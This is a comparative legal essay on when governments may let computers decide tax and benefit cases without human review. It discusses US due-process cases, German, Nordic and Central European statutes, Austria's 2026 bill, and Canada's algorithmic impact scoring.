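The Court's main concern was that stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It contrasted this person with, among others, a taxpayer refused a tax exemption. It added that someone searching for food and shelter is in a poor position to challenge the welfare office. The city objected to the cost, and the Court replied that prompt hearings and skilful use of staff could reduce it. The Court did not decide what kind of hearing is due when nobody disputes the facts, as in many of the cases agencies automate.

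Six years later, the Court reached the opposite result for disability insurance in Mathews v. Eldridge. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the majority opinion. George Eldridge had answered a questionnaire about his health, and the agency had obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then told him by letter that he no longer seemed to be disabled, considered his reply and ended his benefit. Eldridge wanted a hearing before the benefit ended.

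The Court considered three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and the likely value of further safeguards, and the public interest, including cost. Eldridge would receive full back payment if he won, and his benefit, unlike welfare, was not based on financial need. The decision about his benefit depended mainly on medical reports, which a doctor can explain in writing at least as well as in person. The Court conceded that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year and that the hardship might be significant, but it thought other forms of public assistance would be available. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that, because of the wait, the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

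Claimants won 58.6 per cent of the cases that went on to appeal after the agency had reconsidered them. Reversals made up 12.2 per cent of all terminations, or 3.3 per cent excluding the mistakes that the agency had corrected on reconsideration, typically within about two months. An agency and its critics can therefore quote very different error rates from the same files. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless.

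The most useful part of Mathews for a government defending an exemption is its reasoning that procedure should suit most cases rather than rare exceptions. The outcome may then depend on how the court defines the class of cases. Suppose a computer stops benefits whenever the income register shows wages above the limit, and 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong. Among people who have just changed jobs, and may be receiving back pay, the error rate might be 20 per cent. A court that considers job changers separately will probably see a need for an official to review their cases, even if it might see none for the class as a whole.

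In principle, a proportionality test is more demanding than Mathews, because the government must show that no milder measure would achieve its aim. In Mathews, the Court gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the people running the programme. SyRI suggests that the difference can be smaller in practice, since the Dutch court also gave the State some latitude and expected the claimants to prove that their alternative would work.

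Under either American ruling, the 100-euro fee could probably take effect before a hearing. Whether the 800-euro monthly benefit could also stop before a hearing depends on the kind of benefit. If it is means-tested support, the recipient would probably get a hearing first under Goldberg. If it is an insurance benefit earned through past contributions, Mathews may allow the agency to stop paying and resolve the dispute afterwards, even if the recipient has no savings.

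### Germany: standardised rules and limited hardship

Germany's Basic Law guarantees equality, which can require the state to treat different cases differently. But under a doctrine for mass administration, the Federal Constitutional Court lets the legislature use standardised rules and flat rates when an agency handles very many cases. Since 2023, for example, employees have been able to deduct 1,230 euros of work expenses without receipts, and anyone who spent more can claim the higher amount.

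Under the doctrine, the legislature must base the rule on the typical case. Any hardship must affect relatively few people, must not be severe and must be difficult to avoid. The advantages of the simpler rule must also be in reasonable proportion to the inequality it causes. In 2018 the Court held the property tax unconstitutional because tax offices in western Germany were still using values from 1964. The enormous task of revaluing tens of millions of properties did not justify decades of distortion.

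The Court has been stricter about subsistence benefits. In 2010 it accepted a flat-rate basic benefit but required the legislature to provide more for people with unavoidable, continuing needs that the flat rate did not cover. In 2019 it reviewed penalties for unemployed people who failed to cooperate with the job centre. It held that a 30 per cent cut could be lawful, but that a rule requiring the job centre to impose the cut even in cases of exceptional hardship was not. A program cannot detect hardship for which it has no data, so the agency needs a person to whom the recipient can explain the hardship, preferably before payments stop.

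The doctrine does not justify exemptions in general. A flat rate deliberately ignores certain differences between people. But if an employer enters wages under the wrong person and the computer stops that person's benefit, the decision rests on a false fact, and no legislature chose that result for the sake of simplicity. The doctrine's conditions about hardship still apply to exemptions. Under them, a wrong late fee that the taxpayer can have cancelled is tolerable even if it happens fairly often, but wrongly losing a benefit for three months is not.

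### Whether efficiency may count at all

All of these courts weigh public cost against individual rights in some way. Justice Black, dissenting in Goldberg, objected that the majority relied on its own sense of fairness and that nothing indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be". He wanted less protection for welfare recipients, but people who want more can make the same objection. If courts limit rights when protecting them becomes expensive, those rights will be weakest in the agencies with the most cases.

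The best argument for weighing cost is that other claimants bear it. The majority in Mathews observed that money spent protecting people who probably do not qualify may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". Someone who waits two months for a first payment because officials are busy with undisputed cases has rights too, and a court that refuses to consider resources in effect ignores those rights.

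Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to make reasoned, individual decisions, and harm to society at large. Huq finds none sufficient and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. Insisting on human judgement can make results worse. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a machine-learning model that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese predicts that people may eventually demand decisions by AI.

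Huq includes welfare among the fields suited to machine decisions, because agencies decide many cases and have plenty of past data. But the article is mainly about learned models, whose predictions an agency can compare with what later happened. A rule-based program that compares a filing date with a deadline makes no predictions to calibrate. The nearest equivalent would be a right to a low error rate, but somebody would still have to discover the errors. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it.

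Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the assumption that human decisions are so flawed that machines are bound to improve on them. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of error rates would miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human decisions more directly, arguing that those who judge others should be liable to judgement in turn, even if a machine would be more accurate. Unlike a computer, an official who stops a benefit could need one someday. Their main concern is criminal justice, where a judgement also expresses blame.

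German law gives the objection its strictest form. The Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable, so a court may not weigh it against savings of any size, and the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Opponents of exemptions still have to show that an unreviewed decision treats someone this way. That is hard to believe when the decision is a 100-euro fee set by a date, particularly if an official will consider a challenge to it. The claim is much more plausible when a family has lost its income and cannot reach anyone with the power to restore it.

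The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a "right to a human decision" can mean several things. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to choose a human decision-maker from the start, and a ban on machines in certain kinds of decision. Only the ban rules out exemptions for the decisions it covers. A right to contest allows them as long as the reviewer can act before the damage becomes permanent.

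EU law leaves room for both positions. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a state may limit a right proportionately but must respect the right's essence, which no public interest can outweigh. The Charter does not define the essence of the right to a hearing or to an effective remedy. That essence presumably includes at least a real chance to reach someone who can change the decision while a change would still help.

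## Exempting decisions that involve no discretion

A court weighing an exemption wants to know how often the exempt decisions are wrong and how much harm the errors do. Most legislatures that have written exemptions use a test that doesn't require this information. They let a computer decide alone if the law leaves the authority no discretion, on the theory that an official reviewing the decision would have nothing to add. Mäntylä and colleagues call this a typical European way of controlling the risks of automation and think it also secures proportionality. They have a point, because an authority with no choice between outcomes cannot choose a disproportionate one, so parliament has to do any weighing when it passes the rule.

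### Three German provisions

Germany has three codes of administrative procedure because the finance and social affairs ministries insisted on keeping their own when the government drafted the general act of 1976. In *Germany*, a chapter of a comparative study, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) trace the rules on fully automated decisions in all three codes to a 2016 tax reform. The reform let tax offices assess tax entirely by computer, and the legislature added parallel provisions for general administration and social benefits. These rules were partly a restriction because, according to Jančát, several German courts had already accepted fully automated decisions without an explicit legal basis if they were attributable to a public authority.

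Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, is the strictest of the three. It allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", which is room to judge whether the facts meet a legal standard, subject to only partial review by the courts, as when examiners grade a paper. Few laws give this permission. Examples include those on vehicle registration, federal officials' travel expenses and notices of the broadcasting fee, where Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* repeats the condition about discretion word for word. Because a second law is required, the legislature decides which decisions are suitable for automation, rather than the agency that would save money by automating them.

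Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code already allows a tax office to issue, correct or withdraw an assessment by computer alone, using the data it holds and what the taxpayer has declared, if there is "no reason" for an official to handle the individual case. The provision covers tax assessments and closely related acts and does not mention discretion.

Under section 31a of Social Code Book X, which governs benefits, full automation also depends on whether there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Jančát, drawing on German scholars, nevertheless reads the two provisions differently. On this reading, a need to exercise discretion rules out full automation in benefits but not, in principle, in tax. Legal or factual complexity also rules it out in benefits, even when the case involves no discretion. If that reading is right, the benefits provision comes closest to a test of whether an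 official would be of any use. But the wording is so similar that the difference rests on interpretation, and a benefit agency under pressure to save money might prefer the reading that applies to tax.

The general and social codes also require authorities to consider facts a person reports if they are relevant to the individual case and the automated procedure would not have found them. The Landtag of Baden-Württemberg adopted the same duty for that state's authorities. The duty helps a benefit recipient who writes that the wages in the income register are back pay, provided that someone reads the message or the program detects it before payments stop. Because the duty covers only facts that a person reports, it does not help recipients who do not know that the register contains those wages.

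Bavaria replaced the condition about discretion with duties about how authorities run their systems. Its Digital Act of 2022 requires authorities to check their decision algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. They must also offer advice and hearings outside the digital procedure, with contact details that are easy to find. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think the change gives authorities more flexibility within the limits of EU law.

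### Finland, Hungary and Sweden

Section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act allows automation once a case has nothing left for an official to consider. This test applies to the individual case rather than the type of legal rule. In Antti's claim for the cost of driving to work, an official could decide whether his working hours allowed him to take the bus, and a computer could then calculate the tax. This is more precise than banning automation for whole categories of decision, because an official still decides the one question that needs judgment.

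The authority must document the program's rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful and show how it has prevented unlawful discrimination. It must also record who is responsible for each task. Developers and other staff who are not civil servants carry the same criminal liability for these tasks as officials.

Hungary adds conditions about the data and the parties. Under its general procedural code, a computer may decide an application if a statute or government decree permits it, the authority has all the data when the application arrives, the decision requires no deliberation, and no other party has an opposing interest. The last condition would exclude a dispute between two parents over who should receive a child benefit, even if the statute settled it by a fixed rule. Applicants get faster decisions through automation, because the authority has 24 hours for an automatic decision,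 eight days for a simplified procedure with an official and 60 days for a full one. Jančát lists maternity benefits, travel costs for medical treatment and camera-recorded traffic fines among the automated decisions, although most concern certificates and entries in public registers. Officials still handle most Hungarian cases in the simplified procedure because the technical conditions for automation are often missing.

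Sweden's clause has no condition about discretion, data or type of program. Its defenders can argue that general administrative law applies equally to human and automated decisions, so an authority that automates a question it ought to consider individually acts unlawfully even without such a condition. But someone has to bring the case, and Mäntylä and colleagues report that the Swedish courts have not addressed restrictions on automated decisions.

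### Estonia's draft and the Czech bill

Estonia already allows fully automated decisions under its laws on tax, environmental fees and unemployment insurance, but not where the authority must exercise discretion. A 2022 draft amendment to its general procedural act would let a computer exercise discretion, or apply a vague legal term, only if the authority had defined precisely how to do so in publicly available internal rules and had published the algorithm. The person affected could still challenge the decision on the ground that the authority had overlooked relevant circumstances.

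The exception is attractive because authorities already settle much of their discretion in advance. The Finnish tax office, for example, turned its practice on extra time to pay into fixed conditions. Suksi, in *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt*, a study of the legal basis that Finnish law demands for automated decisions, recounts a complaint about such a payment arrangement. The tax office's account of the case omitted that its computer handled these requests if the tax was no more than 10,000 euros. The deputy ombudsman considered this detail essential and had to ask for it separately. Under the Estonian draft, a taxpayer could have read the threshold before applying.

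Publishing a rule does not make it suitable for every case, however. An official who follows an internal guideline can usually depart from it in unusual cases, but a program can do so only in ways its programmers foresaw. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat discretion that an authority has fixed by internal rules as a borderline case in Germany too. They add that automation may be lawful where the circumstances leave only one permissible outcome. That makes sense for a whole class of identical cases, but in a single case somebody would first have to examine the circumstances to establish that no other outcome was possible.

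As of September 2025, the Estonian amendment had not passed and a Czech bill was in its third reading. The Czech bill would let authorities perform procedural acts automatically unless the nature of the matter, the rights of those concerned or the public interest prevented it. It would reserve discretionary decisions and appeals for officials. Jančát finds no special safeguards in the Czech proposal, so people would depend on the ordinary rules of procedure.

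### Vague terms in bound decisions

Lawyers distinguish between discretion and vague legal terms. A tax office has discretion if, under the statute, it "may" extend a deadline. If it "must" extend the deadline when the taxpayer has a valid reason, it has no discretion and the decision is bound, but someone still has to judge what counts as a valid reason. A German court can normally review that judgement in full, so the office has no margin of appreciation either.

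German scholars have noticed the gap. Their example is "prevailing public interest", a term whose application a court can fully review but which they think an algorithm cannot apply. Some would therefore read section 35a as excluding decisions that depend on such terms. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that the provision's history does not support this reading, so section 35a, the strictest of the three German provisions, still allows some difficult questions to be automated.

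A programmer who implements a vague term has to replace it with something the computer can test, and may pick a sensible number just because the program needs one. Finnish researchers cited by Mäntylä and colleagues argue that such choices can hide discretion in the code, and that it can be hard to tell whether a statute's wording allows discretion.

The best reply is that officials have always relied on handbooks and circulars to interpret such terms. The people who wrote those documents also had to pick numbers, and two officials may apply the same handbook differently. A program applies one interpretation to everyone, and lawyers can test it before it takes effect. Finland's parliament insisted on this kind of openness before its general law existed. When the benefits agency Kela was preparing to select 2,000 people at random for a basic income trial, the Constitutional Law Committee objected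 to leaving the selection to program code alone. The resulting act set out the basis for selection and required Kela to publish the code before the trial began.

This reply works well if the number was a reasonable reading of the statute and people can see it. It is weaker if the computer lacks the data the statute makes relevant, because the programmer then has to replace the statutory question with a different one.

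### A worked example: "living together"

Suppose a statute entitles people with low incomes to 800 euros a month and requires the agency to assess two people jointly if they live together as a couple. If a couple's joint income is above the limit, the agency has no choice but to stop the benefit.

The agency's computer can check the population register, which records addresses and family ties but not friendships or romantic relationships. The programmer therefore writes a condition that counts two unrelated adults as a couple if they have shared an address for 12 months. A claimant has rented a room in a colleague's flat for 13 months. The colleague earns 2,300 euros, which puts their combined income over the limit, so the computer stops the claimant's benefit.

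Almost every part of the condition involves a legal judgement. The programmer chose 12 months rather than six or 24, and registered addresses rather than where people sleep. The condition treats flatmates, a live-in carer and a divorced couple who cannot afford to move as couples, but misses partners who keep two addresses. Germany's law on basic income support also uses a one-year period, but only to presume that partners who live together intend to support each other, and claimants can rebut that presumption. Whether two people are partners at all remains a question of fact.

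The national criteria give different results in this case. On its wording, section 35a would permit the automated decision if a special law also did, because the agency has no discretion and a court could review the term in full. Under section 31a of the Social Code, an official should handle the case because the facts are complex, but only if the agency recognises the complexity. Finland's section 53e should require an official to decide whether the two are a couple, after which the computer could do the calculations. Hungary's criterion also favours a decision by an official, because the authority does not have all the data it needs. The Estonian draft would allow an automated decision if the agency had published its 12-month definition. The claimant could then see exactly why the benefit had stopped, but would still have to get it back. Sweden's clause provides no answer.

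Suppose the condition matches 10,000 claimants and 7,000 of them are in couples. The agency would wrongly stop 3,000 benefits and withhold 2.4 million euros a month from people entitled to it. If an official needed two hours to hear from both people and decide, reviewing all 10,000 cases would take 20,000 hours, a year's work for 12 to 13 officials. The agency could reduce that by first writing to all the claimants and giving officials only the cases where the claimant does not confirm being in a couple. If 6,000 of the 7,000 real couples confirmed it, 4,000 cases would remain, a year's work for five officials. The agency would keep paying until an official had decided, so it would overpay some couples, but those mistakes would not leave a claimant without an income.

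### Who decides that a case is routine

In Finland, the authority itself initially judges whether its decisions require discretion or individual consideration. Mäntylä and colleagues note that authorities have some latitude in deciding what counts as mass administration. An authority that wants to automate has an incentive to find that its decisions require no individual consideration.

The Finnish Government and the country's deputy ombudsman disagree about how much discretion tax decisions involve. The Government describes most of them as calculation or inference from clear facts. In the 2019 decision that Suksi analyses, the deputy ombudsman said that taxation involves independent discretion and a significant power to interfere with people's rights. For taxes that people must report and pay themselves, the tax office was then issuing more than 112,000 automated decisions a year based on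 its own estimate of the tax due. In these cases it added a penalty of 25 per cent of the estimated tax. Estimating what somebody owes when no return has arrived seems to require judgement, unless one regards the judgement as complete once the formula exists.

One of the complaints behind the decision concerned a taxpayer whose return contained a contradiction about the type of tax. The tax office's computer sent several requests for clarification, failed to resolve the contradiction and issued an assessment, with a 20 per cent increase, for tax the person had already paid. The tax office cancelled it after the taxpayer applied for a correction. Each step probably looked routine, but an official who read the taxpayer's first reply might have seen what was wrong. In another case, the computer sent unfounded demands to 11,000 farmers and other primary producers, threatening them with estimated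 assessments and penalties. The tax office said that none of them suffered any tax consequences.

Requiring a special law for each type of decision, as section 35a does, takes the first choice away from the authority. Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of public administration, moved towards this approach in a 2021 decision on Kela. The chancellor found the legal basis for Kela's automated decisions insufficient, although he did not suspect it of failing to protect its clients' rights. He doubted that a general law would be enough on its own and proposed examining whether benefits needed special legislation. Such legislation would oblige ministers to explain why decisions on housing allowance, for instance, are routine. It would also be slow, and parliament might know less than the agency about which cases cause trouble.

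In theory, courts can correct a bad classification. In Germany, a fully automated decision without the required legal basis is generally unlawful but not void, so it stands unless somebody challenges it in time. A court may even disregard the breach as a procedural error that did not affect the outcome. If the decision required discretion, the error is more serious and the decision may be void. The claimant still has to discover that the decision was fully automated and should not have been.

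### Hardship under a strict rule

A decision can be bound, free of vague terms and correct on the facts, and still cause serious hardship. Supporters of the no-discretion test reply that a reviewing official could not have helped, because the statute would have bound the official too. In their view, if someone loses a benefit for being one euro over the limit, the fault lies with the law, and anyone who wants a different result should ask parliament to change it.

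This is right about the 100-euro late fee where the statute makes no exceptions. But many statutes do make exceptions, often in a separate provision that the person affected may not know about. The Finnish fee, for example, can be waived for a valid reason. The file may contain no grounds for an exception only because nobody asked about them.

A legislature may also be tempted to remove an exception to make a rule easier to automate, which satisfies the no-discretion test by making the law harsher. The German Constitutional Court's 2019 ruling on benefit cuts limits how far a legislature can do this with subsistence benefits. The Court struck down a rigid rule that a program could have applied without error. The test can also rule out exemptions for decisions that would hardly hurt anyone, such as a discretionary decision to give every taxpayer an extra month to pay.

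### Why learned models are usually excluded

Finland excludes learned models from final decisions. Estonia's draft would exclude self-learning algorithms that can change their own parameters, and any algorithm whose general logic the published rules do not explain. The German provisions do not specify a type of program, which Mäntylä and colleagues take to mean that a German system could learn from data. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer observe that German authorities mainly use deterministic algorithms, which follow fixed steps and always give the same result for the same data, and that these suit the standardised decisions section 35a is meant for.

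The theory that justifies automating decisions also gives a reason to exclude learned models. An Austrian constitutional ruling from 1980 accepted a computer-produced decision as the authority's own if an official approved the printout, or if the authority had approved the program and the program left the computer's operators no room to decide. In the second case, the authority has made the decision in advance by approving the conditions. It cannot do that with a learned model whose conditions it has never seen. If it approves the model because it performed well in tests, it is trusting the model to make decisions that the authority has not made in advance.

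The other objections are that people cannot predict what a learned model will decide and cannot get proper reasons afterwards. Both are especially serious in bound decisions, because the statute prescribes a particular outcome for particular facts. A model that is right in 99.5 per cent of a million such cases still gets 5,000 wrong, and those errors may have nothing obvious in common. A badly written rule may well do more damage, but once someone finds the error, the agency can list and correct every case it affected.

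The exclusion doesn't stop learned models from assisting with a decision, and Suksi notes that Finnish law leaves room for this. A model might read a scanned payslip and pass the wages to a rule-based program, which compares them with the income limit. If the model reads 1,200 euros as 2,100, the program may apply the rule correctly and still stop the benefit of someone whose wages are below the limit. A ban on learned models in the final step therefore protects people only if the facts that reach that step are reliable.

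### Austria's 2026 proposal

Austria may drop the restriction to bound decisions and rule-based programs. A government bill of June 2026, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, would amend the general procedural act. Tax offices have their own code, but the act applies to many other authorities. The highest authority in each field could choose, by regulation, which matters a computer may decide alone, provided they are suitable given the facts, the legal questions and the state of the art. The bill does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions or machine-learning models.

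Under the Austrian bill, the authority must have a determining influence on the automated process. This requires "sufficient" technical traceability, a documented test phase, the ability to intervene and ongoing checks. These conditions build on older Austrian case law, which the bill's explanatory notes (Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*) set out at length. If a person objects within two weeks, the decision lapses, and the authority may not fully automate the new one.

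Critics had objected to an earlier draft in April. In *KI in der Verwaltung*, written for the digital rights organisation epicenter.works, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) welcomed a legal framework in principle. Klagsverband (2026), an Austrian anti-discrimination association, complained that the draft was unclear about whether it covered systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. In September, with a parliamentary debate due that autumn, epicenter.works' *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026) urged particular caution about generative AI. An annex from epicenter.works argued that opacity and bias are inherent in the technology and that changing supplier would not remove them.

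The bill only partly answers the objection about predictability. Authorities would have to publish which matters they automate and general information about the logic involved, but not the conditions that decide a case, which Estonia's draft would require. A claimant could learn that a computer handles housing support but still be unable to work out what it will decide. Testing may show the authority that a model is usually right, but the claimant still would not know where the limit lies.

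Existing Austrian case law goes further than the bill on the duty to give reasons, because an authority must justify a refusal regardless of what its computer can do. A language model can write fluent reasons for stopping a benefit, but those reasons may not describe how the system reached its result, and the Court of Justice requires that description. A learned model that only grants applications in full would avoid much of this problem, because those decisions need no reasons.

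## Exempting decisions by how much is at stake

A learned model that only grants applications can do little harm to applicants even when it is wrong. Consequences are not part of the no-discretion test, but several legislatures and governments do consider them, and they measure them in very different ways.

### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

In 2019, Canada's federal government introduced rules that tie human involvement in automated decisions to a system's assessed impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers rule-based programs, learned models and, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms, systems that only help an official to decide. Before a department puts such a system into use, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment,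 which places the system at one of four levels. The computer may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior managers, and added more detailed questions to the assessment. The directive still requires more human involvement at higher impact levels.

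In the directive's 2023 text, the effects of Level I decisions are often brief and reversible, those of Level III are ongoing and hard to reverse, and those of Level IV are permanent. A 100-dollar late fee would fit Level I. A stopped benefit is harder to place, because paying arrears later does not repair all the harm. Departments choose a level by adding up points rather than by reading these descriptions.

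The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce that risk, worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 or more), its risk score falls by 15 per cent. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 per cent is Level II, 51 to 75 per cent is Level III, and above 75 per cent is Level IV. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, which start at 86 points when percentages are rounded to whole numbers.

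### Scoring a tax credit and a disability benefit

Suppose one department wants to automate a tax credit of 60 dollars a year, and another wants to automate a disability benefit of 800 dollars a month. The maximum score for each area in this table is official, but the two sets of scores are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Tax credit | Disability benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 5 | 13 |
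| System | 17 | 4 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 8 | 33 |
| Data | 55 | 17 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 38 | 100 |
| Percentage | 100% | 22% | 59% |
| Level | | I | III |

The tax credit is safely exempt, because its score would have to rise by 48 points before a human had to make the decision. A rise of six points would move it to Level II, where the department has to consult an outside expert but the computer can still decide alone.

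The disability benefit is much closer to the threshold. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, its score falls from 100 to 85 (50 per cent), the system drops to Level II, and the computer may refuse the benefit by itself. With 61 points, the score stays at 100 and an official has to decide every case. Giving credit for mitigation makes some sense, because good data checks and an easy way to complain make errors rarer or shorter-lived. But a department also earns points for consulting people about the project and for protecting privacy, neither of which is much help to a claimant whose file contains the wrong medical report.

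The impact area covers rights, health, economic interests and how reversible the decision is, yet it accounts for less than a third of the points. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, so grave consequences alone never trigger a human decision. The other four areas add up to 109 points, enough for Level III even if the impact score were zero. The questionnaire measures how risky an automation project is as a whole, which is useful for deciding how thoroughly to test it but less reliable for deciding whether a claimant needs an official.

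The level also applies to the whole system. If a program grants 9,000 applications and refuses 1,000, the same level applies to both groups, although only the refused applicants are likely to want a human to review their decisions.

### Departments that score themselves

The department that wants to automate fills in the questionnaire. The instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown. In the disability example, a department that had never studied how long the harm from a wrong refusal lasts, or whom it affects most, might therefore score 15 fewer risk points and end up at Level II. A cautious rule would assign the highest score to unknown answers, which would give departments a reason to find out.

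The department's self-assessment is subject to some checks. The department must repeat it before the system goes live, publish the result and keep it up to date, and the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance. Researchers and claimants' organisations can therefore read the answers and dispute them. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* helps departments arrange expert review, but this review is compulsory only from Level II. A department that wrongly scores itself at Level I therefore need not consult the experts who might have noticed the mistake.

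The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system for managing the employment insurance workload, based on an older questionnaire, gave a risk score of 30 and a level of I. The department therefore needed neither peer review nor a notice to claimants. It explained that the process gives priority to active claims and that officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. A low level is plausible for a system that mainly prioritizes work, but a person whose claim is no longer active may also be owed money and has to know to ask.

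The scores are also hard to compare over time. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, describes how the designers have repeatedly re-evaluated the tool and updated its criteria. That is good practice for a new tool, but two systems at the same level may have been scored on different questions.

### Letting the computer say yes

A simpler measure of the stakes is whether people get what they asked for. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), a Finnish amending act, waives the requirement of free reconsideration if an automated decision grants the person's claim and the claim does not concern anyone else. The second condition serves much the same purpose as Hungary's rule about opposing interests.

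Finnish tax law allows automated decisions in the taxpayer's favour even where the no-discretion test would not. *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), which amends the law on tax assessment, lets the computer grant a request for reconsideration if the taxpayer presents a new claim or new evidence. The computer may do so even if the case would ordinarily need individual consideration, provided the agency's risk assessment shows that the request is clearly justified. The agency must check for warning signs such as unusually large or small figures and contradictions with its own data. The legislature thus accepted less certain decisions because errors would favour the taxpayer.

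Finnish Customs automates almost all its decisions on this basis. In 2024, computers made about 13.4 million of its roughly 13.7 million decisions, or 98 per cent. If Customs does not accept a declaration, it hears the customer and an official decides. However, the computer can reject a request to invalidate an import declaration, and it can close a matter when the customer has missed a deadline. Sanctions always go to officials. Officials made the remaining 300,000 or so decisions, so reserving adverse decisions for them need not bring an agency to a halt. But Customs can rely on so few officials because most importers declare their goods in a form it can accept. A disability benefit with a refusal rate of 40 per cent would need far more officials.

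Norway's immigration directorate uses the same division. Advokatforeningen's *Årstalen 2025* (2025), a speech from the Norwegian bar association, mentions Ada, a case-handling system that makes favourable decisions on family reunification. Applicants not approved by such a system have to wait for an official. Many may have valid claims but unusual documents, so an agency should use the staff time it saves to shorten their wait.

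It is not always obvious whether a decision is favourable. With Austria's automated study grants, for example, a student who expected 600 euros a month and receives 400 has a grant, but has also been refused 200 euros. Treating the decision as favourable would be especially unfair because it could then come without reasons. The Finnish rule for tax reconsiderations avoids this difficulty because, according to the Finnish Government, the computer may not decide a claim that it would reject even in part.

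Accepting everything a person claims does not guarantee a correct result either. A taxpayer who has never heard of a deduction will not claim it, and the computer will accept the return without it. A favourable mistake can also lead to an adverse decision later. If a program overpays a student by 150 euros a month for ten months, the agency may demand 1,500 euros back after the student has spent it. An exemption for favourable decisions is much safer if an official handles any recovery and people can keep money they received in good faith.

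Finland lets its tax office refuse some requests automatically, such as an application for more time to file that arrives after the deadline. In its bill, the Finnish Government estimated that officials would need about two person-years a year, costing 120,000 euros, to handle these refusals together with refused payment arrangements and refused requests to suspend enforcement. For an agency of this size, that saving is a weak argument that automation is necessary, although refusing an application that was plainly too late also does little harm. The case for automation is far stronger for individuals' tax withholding rates and advance tax, because the bill estimated that having officials check them would require at least 800 more person-years, costing 48 million euros annually. For payment arrangements, the Government proposed a compromise that lets applicants state in their online request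 that they do not want an automated refusal.

### Finland's 200-euro limit

Finland's parliament made taxpayers' right to be heard on automated late-filing fees depend on the size of the fee. Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki oma-aloitteisten verojen verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), in force since January 2024, concerns taxes that people report and pay themselves, such as VAT. If the fee is more than 200 euros, the tax office must give the taxpayer a chance to explain before imposing it, unless a hearing is obviously unnecessary. For fees of up to 200 euros, it has to do so only if there is a special reason.

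This limit applies to hearings and does not itself require an official to approve every larger fee, but it restores one of the main things an exemption takes away.

The daily fee reaches its maximum of 135 euros after 45 days. If the return is later than that, the tax office adds 2 per cent of the tax reported late. The total charge therefore exceeds the 200-euro threshold when that tax is more than 3,250 euros. The tax office can charge up to 15,000 euros per tax and period, which few people would consider minor.

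The limit stems from a 2017 objection by parliament's Constitutional Law Committee to a similar fee for employers and others who report to the national income register. The committee saw no good reason to impose a fairly high punitive charge without hearing the person, and wanted a hearing to be the main rule for fees above 135 euros. The legislature set the limit at 200 euros instead, and later used the same figure for VAT and the other self-reported taxes.

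The difference of 65 euros has a large effect on how many hearings are required. The agency issued about 297,850 late fees for tax periods in 2020. Some 19,000 were between 135 and 200 euros, and only about 4,980 were higher. A 135-euro limit would have required hearings in about 8 per cent of cases, while the 200-euro limit requires them in fewer than 2 per cent.

Hearings at this level are cheap. The Finnish Government expected the new procedure to take one person-year of work annually, costing 60,000 euros, plus about 50,000 euros once for changes to the computer system. The annual cost is about 12 euros for each of the 4,980 fees. At that rate, holding hearings for fees below the limit as well would bring the total to about 3.6 million euros a year. That is more than a fifth of what the fees bring in, since the average fee is 55 euros. A 12-euro hearing for everyone charged 55 euros is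 hard to justify. With the lower limit of 135 euros, though, hearings would have cost less than 300,000 euros a year, which a tax office could surely afford.

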